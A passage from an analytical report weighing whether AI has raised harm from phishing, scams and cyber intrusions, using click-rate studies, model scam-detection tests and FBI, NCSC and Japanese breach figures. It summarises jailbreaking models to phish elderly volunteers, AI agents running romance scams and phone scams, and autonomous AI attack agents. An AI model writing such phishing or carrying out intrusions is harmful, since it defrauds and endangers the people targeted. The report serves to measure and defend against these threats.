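Even with such small groups, this is good evidence that tailored AI emails beat generic spam. The tie with human experts is much less certain, since the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 percent. The experts also wrote one email, about a research project, for all their recipients instead of researching each person. A formatting error changed the link in 11 of the 24 copies, and recipients clicked the link in 8 of those but only 5 of the other 13.

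A year earlier, AI-written phishing emails had been clearly less effective than human-written ones. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding and Park, 2024) tested 112 people and reported click rates of 30 to 44 percent for emails by GPT-4, against 69 to 79 percent for emails that people wrote using expert rules. The gap closed partly because AI improved and partly because the human-written emails did worse in the later study, which used different emails and participants.

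For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to send 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11 percent) clicked. The test had no control group, so it shows that AI emails can fool older people but not that they do so better than human-written ones. It also doesn't show that seniors are harder to fool than students, because the seniors got emails from a stock set of nine (Carrier Management, 2025) instead of individually researched ones. Receiving several within a few days may also have made them cautious.

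All these experiments ended with a click, but a real victim would still have to enter a password or send money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often people who click go on to do this, so they used figures from legitimate online marketing, where 0.6 to 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a sale. At those rates, a click rate of 54 percent would produce between 3 and 43 victims per 1,000 recipients.

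### Long conversations and cloned voices

Some of the costliest frauds take weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts the victim and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds that run these scams, many of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to work. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff worked only on making first contact and building trust, mostly by text and from scripts.

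Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could do that job. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI agent. They trusted the AI more, and 46 percent did what it asked, compared with 18 percent for the human (10 people and 4, if everyone got both requests). The sample is small and a week is shorter than most real scams, but the result gives no reason to think victims are safer with an AI.

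Automated phone scams also work. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI caller phoned 240 people who were playing a company secretary, and 124 of them revealed fictional sensitive information. In the first group of 60, who were told only to act professionally, 46 revealed it. In the last group, who had been warned, 20 did. The warnings, which required no AI, seem to have helped a lot.

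People can't reliably recognize AI voices by ear either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones in short clips of scam calls. The AI voices came from an ordinary text-to-speech program and didn't imitate anyone the listeners knew, so the result is only indirect evidence about the call from the "grandson". A grandmother knows her grandson's voice, which should help her, but she may be too frightened to listen critically.

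### How well AI recognizes a scam

Heiding and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97 percent of the phishing emails, including every AI-written one, and raised no false alarms. But with only 18 legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent. GPT-4o did far worse on the same emails.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu and Butler, 2026) tested something closer to what an ordinary user does. Lu and Butler collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit and asked four models whether each text looked like a scam. In a smaller test, *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) compared GPT-4 with and without access to a set of labeled scams.

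| Model | Scams missed | Genuine messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Heiding and colleagues) | 3% | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-4o (Heiding and colleagues) | about 74% | 2 of 18 |
| GPT-5 (Lu and Butler) | 18.8% | – |
| Llama 3.3 (Lu and Butler) | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Fraud, tuned to detect fraud (Lu and Butler) | – | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 (*LLM-Assisted Authentication*) | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4 with labeled scams (*LLM-Assisted Authentication*) | 5.8% | 3.5% |

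False alarms matter most when a model checks every message. Suppose a patient receives 1,000 genuine messages and 10 scams in a month. A filter with Llama 3.3's error rates would catch about nine of the scams and wrongly flag five genuine messages. A filter with the error rates of GPT-4 on its own would also catch about nine scams, but it would flag 172 genuine messages, and the patient would soon ignore it. Even Llama 3.3's false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent may be too favorable, because Lu and Butler's genuine texts were casual conversations, not the bank alerts and delivery notices that scams imitate.

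These models are all older than the best ones of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. But some messages are hard to classify, even for people. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,742 real samples into scam, clean and uncertain. The best of nine models agreed with their labels only 65 percent of the time. The human labelers had marked 29 percent of the samples as uncertain because they couldn't tell from the text alone.

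Slow scams are especially hard to recognize, since an opening text such as "Hi, is this Anna?" contains nothing fraudulent. Lu and Butler's models did worst on these "wrong number" openings. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which caught none of them. Attackers can also test a message on the same models that defenders use and rewrite it until it passes.

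### The victim has to suspect something first

All these tests begin when somebody gives the message to a model. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, suggests that many people may not take that step. In an operation called Level Up, agents find and warn people who are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments. Of the 3,780 victims they notified in 2025, 78 percent hadn't known they were being scammed.

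If the other 22 percent had all asked a chatbot that catches 81 percent of scams, as GPT-5 did in Lu and Butler's test, it would have warned 18 percent of all victims. This figure understates how much chatbots help the public as a whole, because people who checked early and walked away never became victims for the FBI to find. But for those already taken in, having access to a chatbot would have made little difference.

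How people ask also matters. Heiding and colleagues found that models detected phishing much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked its purpose. A receptionist who suspects nothing might ask for help drafting a polite reply to the supplier without asking whether the email is suspicious.

An AI agent that reads all incoming mail would check for fraud without being asked. But *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that such agents could miss more than 97 percent of phishing emails under the worst instructions tested, while people fall for roughly 9 to 20 percent in simulations. Somebody therefore has to set the agent up well and keep testing it, which a mail provider can do for millions of customers at once.

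### Protection from mail providers, phone companies and banks

Mail providers already stop a lot of fraud before anyone sees it. Lu and Butler say that spam filters in regular use typically keep both kinds of error, blocking legitimate mail and letting spam through, below 1 percent. Heiding and colleagues had to get past such filters to run their experiment, so they toned down their control email until mail programs accepted it and sent their messages in batches of ten. Their click rates therefore measure how people respond to emails that have already passed the filters.

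Even when AI words every message differently, providers can still check the sender's address, the links and the volume of mail. They could also have a language model read every email, which cost $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails in Heiding and colleagues' tests. Under their middle estimates, a tailored phishing email earns the attacker about $1.70 on average. If victims lose the same amount, the losses prevented would cover the cost of reading every email once at least one in every 190 to 570 is a tailored attack. A provider could lower the cost by letting an ordinary filter handle the easy cases first.

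Link checkers help much less. VirusTotal, a service that combines more than 70 security scanners, had never checked 71 percent of the 31,288 links in Lu and Butler's scam messages. Only about 10 percent of all the links had ever been flagged by any scanner.

Phone companies can detect when one number calls thousands of strangers, but scammers rent new numbers and use disposable SIM cards. They also move promising victims to encrypted apps, where neither the phone company nor the app's operator can read the conversation. The phone still has to decrypt the messages to display them, so its maker could run a scam detector on the device without sending private messages anywhere, though frequent false alarms would be just as annoying there.

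Banks can stop a fraud even after the victim has been deceived. One of the seniors who clicked in the Reuters test, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment. When victims report a transfer quickly, the FBI asks banks to freeze the money. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58 percent.

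A bank can know that an account has already been used for fraud, which a customer's chatbot can't. In March 2025 a homebuyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had it frozen. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier case, the receiving bank raised the alarm and the sending bank recalled the money, without anyone needing to judge whether the emails were convincing or written by AI.

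But the $679 million is only about 3 percent of the losses people reported to the FBI that year. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which a bank generally can't recall once it leaves the customer's account. For this type of fraud, an early warning may be the only protection that works. The FBI estimates that Level Up saved the people it notified in 2025 about $226 million, or $60,000 each.

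### Official losses and AI's share of them

People who complained to the FBI reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26 percent from 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, 59 percent more than the year before.

The FBI counted AI separately for the first time, and found 22,364 complaints with some reference to it and $893 million in losses:

| Type of fraud | Total losses | Losses with a reported link to AI |
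|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $3.0 billion | $30 million |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million |
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million |

Calls that imitate a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million, which is very little for such a well-known scam.

The trade publication SecureWorld (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the figure probably far understates losses from frauds that used AI. The receptionist can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the supplier's email, and the FBI says many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. But the figure could still overstate the losses AI added, because some of these victims would have lost the same money to a scammer without AI. The added losses could be well below $893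 million or several times as much. We also can't tell how much of the year's increase came from AI, because there is no AI figure for 2024.

### The case that AI helps individuals more than it harms them

OpenAI has made the best case that AI helps individuals more than scammers. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. OpenAI sees millions of such checks a month, and in every scam operation the report covers, ChatGPT had helped people recognize the scam. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that attackers had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. Scammers were already good at persuading people, but most of their targets had nobody they could ask at any hour, so the targets may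 have gained more from AI.

The three-to-one ratio compares uses, but one use by a scammer can reach many people. Suppose scammers make a million requests that each produce 100 messages, while the public makes three million checks. At most 3 percent of the messages get checked. If one message in 10,000 succeeds, there are 10,000 victims. If one check in 200 stops somebody from paying, the checks prevent 15,000 losses, but if only one in 500 does, they prevent 6,000. Nobody has measured how often the messages succeed or how often a check stops a payment. Both totals may also overstate AI's effect, because many people who check a message already distrust it and might have deleted it anyway, and some of the 10,000 victims would also have fallen for a message written by hand.

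The ratio also leaves out scammers who use other models, including open-weight ones. And it dates from October 2025, when gangs still relied heavily on human labor for long conversations. If they replace that labor with agents like the one Gressel and colleagues tested, they could give far more people weeks of personal attention, and victims would have little reason to ask a chatbot about someone they consider a friend.

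OpenAI's claim may still be true, especially if people make a habit of checking any request for money. But the receptionist can check more reliably without AI, by calling the supplier on the number from an old invoice before changing the bank details. This works however well the email is written, and the patient can do the same by hanging up and calling the grandson.

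## Whether total harm has risen

According to the equal-tools argument, AI helps attackers and defenders about equally. If that is right, AI should not have raised the total harm from computer intrusions by much. Most figures up to the summer of 2026 fit that prediction. Since September, attackers seem to have broken into many more organizations, at least in Japan. But nobody has shown how much of the increase AI caused, and the counts are little guide to how much victims lost.

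### What each side predicts

If the defender version of the equal-tools argument is right, there may be many more attempts, but better defenses would cut the success rate by about as much, so harm would stay on its pre-AI trend. If the argument from scale is right, harm would rise above that trend unless defenses improved enough. The number of victims would also grow faster than criminals' income, because cheaper attempts would make it profitable to attack less valuable targets.

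The human-attacker version predicts nothing about the total, because it only compares AI systems acting alone with people who use AI.

Even a perfect measure of total harm would not settle the dispute. If harm rose, AI might not be the cause, or the rise might be the early phase of a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which growing investment by both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later. If harm stayed flat, attackers might have been slow to adopt the new tools.

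### Twice as many recorded flaws

The steepest increase is in the number of recorded vulnerabilities. An authorized organization gives each publicly reported flaw a catalog number called a CVE identifier. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 of these for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

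A recorded flaw harms nobody by itself, and many people who report flaws are trying to get them fixed. The number of recorded flaws also depends on how organizations keep the records. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the body that manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, mentions numbering organizations that are clearing their backlogs. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organizations may also now issue identifiers. jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) points out that the Linux kernel team gives identifiers to bugs it knows may not be vulnerabilities. But that practice began in 2024, according to Epoch AI (2026), so it inflated the 2025 total too and can't explain much of the doubling.

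The new flaws also seem milder on average. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of critical flaws has roughly halved. If the total doubled over the same period, the number of critical flaws hardly changed.

### How many flaws attackers used

VulnCheck also lists the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In mid-November these made up about 1.4 percent of the recorded total, the same share as in the first half of the year. If the share stays constant while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, for example from 700 out of 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000.

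The actual increase over 2025 was smaller, because the share was higher that year. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, or 1.8 percent of that year's total. By mid-November 2026, it had added 1,363 for that year, which is 54 percent more than in all of 2025 and nearly 80 percent more per month.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell from 2025 to 2026, though comparing CyberScoop's figure for 2025 with the 1.4 percent for 2026 would suggest a rise. CyberScoop reported that attackers had exploited only 1 percent of the flaws published in 2025, or 422. That figure leaves out older flaws that attackers first used in 2025, while the 2026 figure includes older flaws first used that year.

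The lists also differ greatly in length. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 239 for its own list and 82 for the US government's. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports Google's count.

| List | Period | Exploited flaws | Per month |
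|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 2025 | 884 | 74 |
| VulnCheck | January to June 2026 | 495 | 83 |
| VulnCheck | January to mid-November 2026 | 1,363 | 131 |
| Google | 2025 | 127 | 11 |
| Google | January to August 2026 | 141 | 18 |
| Flashpoint | January to June 2026 | 239 | 40 |
| US government | January to June 2026 | 82 | 14 |

The first-half figures are some of the best evidence for the equal-tools argument. The number of recorded flaws rose by 45 percent on the previous six months, but the number exploited rose by only 10 percent. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, hardly more than in earlier years. Of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, attackers used only 14, or 1.3 percent, a rate no higher than for other flaws. Garrity called the impact of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest", but warned that attackers often start using a flaw months or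 years after its publication.

The figures for the fall look worse. Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists including VulnCheck's, counted 674 newly exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. About eleven weeks later, VulnCheck's count alone had reached 1,363. If the counts are comparable, the pace more than tripled, from about 84 a month through August to about 280 a month afterward. But VulnCheck may have added a batch of older cases, or the two sources may date their entries differently.

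More people are also looking for attacks. In the first half of the year, 79 sources were each the first to report that attackers were using a particular flaw. Garrity links a 2024 jump in exploited flaws to security firms that had begun assigning ID numbers to flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites. Some of the growth since then may also come from better records.

The lists don't show whether the attackers used AI. Google's researchers call it only "possible" that AI is helping attackers turn published patches into exploits. In one of their examples, a third party's AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were within seven days. AI that searches for flaws on defenders' behalf can therefore increase the number of exploited flaws even if no attacker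 uses AI.

### What a count of flaws leaves out

A flaw counts once on these lists whether attackers use it against one company or 100,000, so the lists can leave out many attacks. For example, an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, a free program for keeping medical records. On 8 November VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR and set up decoy systems running it in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days from only 12 internet addresses.

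Those attacks involved eight flaws, so they added at most eight entries to VulnCheck's list, and they added none to the US government's. The thousand attempts came from 12 addresses, which suggests automation, but ordinary scripts could have made them. Since the targets were decoys, neither the number of attacks nor the number of flaws measures harm to real clinics.

*What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, Microsoft, 2026) finds that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Total harm could therefore double with no change in the number of exploited flaws, if attackers use the same few against twice as many victims. The number of exploited flaws could also double without raising total harm, if hardly anyone uses the newly exploited ones.

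The lists also miss break-ins that don't exploit a software flaw. Many of the AI agents that the NCSC described got in through leaked or factory-set passwords, which have no CVE identifier. The lists may therefore miss much of the increase that the argument from scale predicts.

### What officials reported during 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI's effect on how often attacks happen was still unknown. In June, the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI would transform attack and defense within months.

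The NCSC's annual review, which covers the year to the end of August, says AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)). But Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. At the review's launch on 3 November, the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented number of incidents in the coming months.

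Three weeks later the NCSC reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, so the rise began before Horne's prediction. The agency may have needed that long to see it because victims have to notice and report a break-in, and investigators have to find signs of AI.

Attacks that use AI can become more common without the total number of attacks rising. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 intrusions a month, and the number involving AI rises from 50 to 400. If criminals would have carried out the additional 350 anyway with other tools, the total is still 1,000. The NCSC describes agents that work quickly and cheaply across many targets, which makes a larger total likely, but it doesn't measure that total.

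American officials have been similarly vague about numbers. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in early December it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running such campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order requires the term.

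The FBI warning offers better evidence of AI involvement than any of the flaw counts. The FBI drew on its own investigations and victims' reports. It lists traces that agents leave, such as rapid changes to failed requests and, with the Artex framework, sometimes the tool's name in the network traffic. An attacker can remove the name, so investigators probably miss some cases. But the warning describes methods and doesn't count victims or losses. Investigators have also only recently learned what to look for, so some of the apparent increase could be attacks they would once have attributed to people.

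### The British forecast to 2028

The NCSC has also published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment that looks ahead to 2028. According to Martin, the agency thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then. In British intelligence reports, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent. The agency also expects China and Russia to be using AI "routinely" in their cyber operations.

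Both predictions could come true without total harm rising. A single ransomware attack would fulfil the first, even if the same gang would have attacked the same power company without AI. The second is about how states work, not how often they succeed. The agency also believes that the structural advantage "will remain with defenders" because they own the systems and can change and monitor them, though it adds that they have to invest to realize this advantage.

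### Japan's breach reports

Japan has some of the clearest numbers on successful break-ins. Businesses there report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives its figures for unauthorized access, from which the daily rates follow:

| Period | Reports | Per day |
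|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The rate had nearly doubled by the spring and summer, when the regulator was still receiving fewer than 200 reports a month. In October the rate was five times September's. The figures leave out banks and telephone companies, so the true total is higher. After the count ended, Sony Life Insurance, the retailer Don Quijote, the game publisher Bandai Namco and Kyushu University all disclosed possible leaks on a single day in late October.

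Businesses file these reports, though, and one break-in can produce many of them. *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that a private-sector survey found a surge in breaches through outsourced services such as email distribution platforms. In the first 16 days of October, the regulator received about 670 more reports than the roughly 160 it would have received at September's pace. If seven service providers had each exposed the data of 100 client businesses, that would account for all the extra reports.

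Such a chain of reports would still be bad for the clients, whose customers' data leaked either way. It would also fit the argument from scale quite well, since attacking one supplier is an easy way to reach many businesses. But it would mean that the number of intrusions had grown far less than fivefold. The news may also have prompted some businesses to check their systems and find older break-ins. For that alone to explain October's increase, about four in five of the month's reports would have to be ones that nobody would have made in September, which seems unlikely.

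The total of 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population, is less informative. It counts people again each time a different company leaks their data. Six incidents involved more than 10 million people each, so one very large leak can change the total more than hundreds of small ones. The total also doesn't measure what people lost, because a leaked email address may never lead to any harm.

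It is less clear that AI caused the surge. *Double Trouble* (2026), published by Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. TrendAI's investigation confirmed that attackers used AI against Japanese targets in the fall, but the most automated of them is known to have tested only about 16 organizations in Japan, far too few to account for the increase. Investigators could estimate AI's share by checking a random sample of the 830 reports for the traces that the FBI describes. Even if they found those traces in half of the cases, some of those businesses might have been broken into without AI.

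The timing does point toward AI. The NCSC noticed the change in September, and the FBI and the Japanese regulator's figures both put it in October, a few months after strong open-weight models became available. A worldwide change in attackers' tools would explain this better than a problem peculiar to Japan. But the accounts aren't fully independent, because a warning in one country leads investigators elsewhere to look for the same thing.

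### Ransom payments and insurance claims

None of these counts measures total losses. The FBI's total for 2025 predates the fall surge and is mostly fraud. Ransom payments and insurance claims better reflect what intrusions cost, but either could move in the opposite direction from actual losses.

Ransom payments can fall while total harm rises, because they measure only what attackers earn. Suppose 1,000 companies suffer ransomware attacks in one year, 40 percent of them pay $200,000, and each spends $500,000 on recovery. The next year there are 2,000 victims, but better backups mean that only 15 percent pay. The criminals' income falls from $80 million to $60 million, while the victims' total costs rise from $580 million to $1.06 billion.

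Insurance claims include recovery costs and lost business, so they are a better measure of harm to insured companies. But they leave out victims without a cyber policy, such as a small dental practice, and cheap attacks put that kind of victim at risk. Total claims can also rise because more companies buy insurance, or fall because insurers turn away the worst-protected ones. The number of claims per 1,000 policies corrects for growth in the number of policies, but not for insurers turning companies away.

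Both measures also lag behind the attacks. A company that discovers a break-in in November may not know the full cost until the following spring, so even complete totals for 2026 would probably miss part of the damage from the fall.
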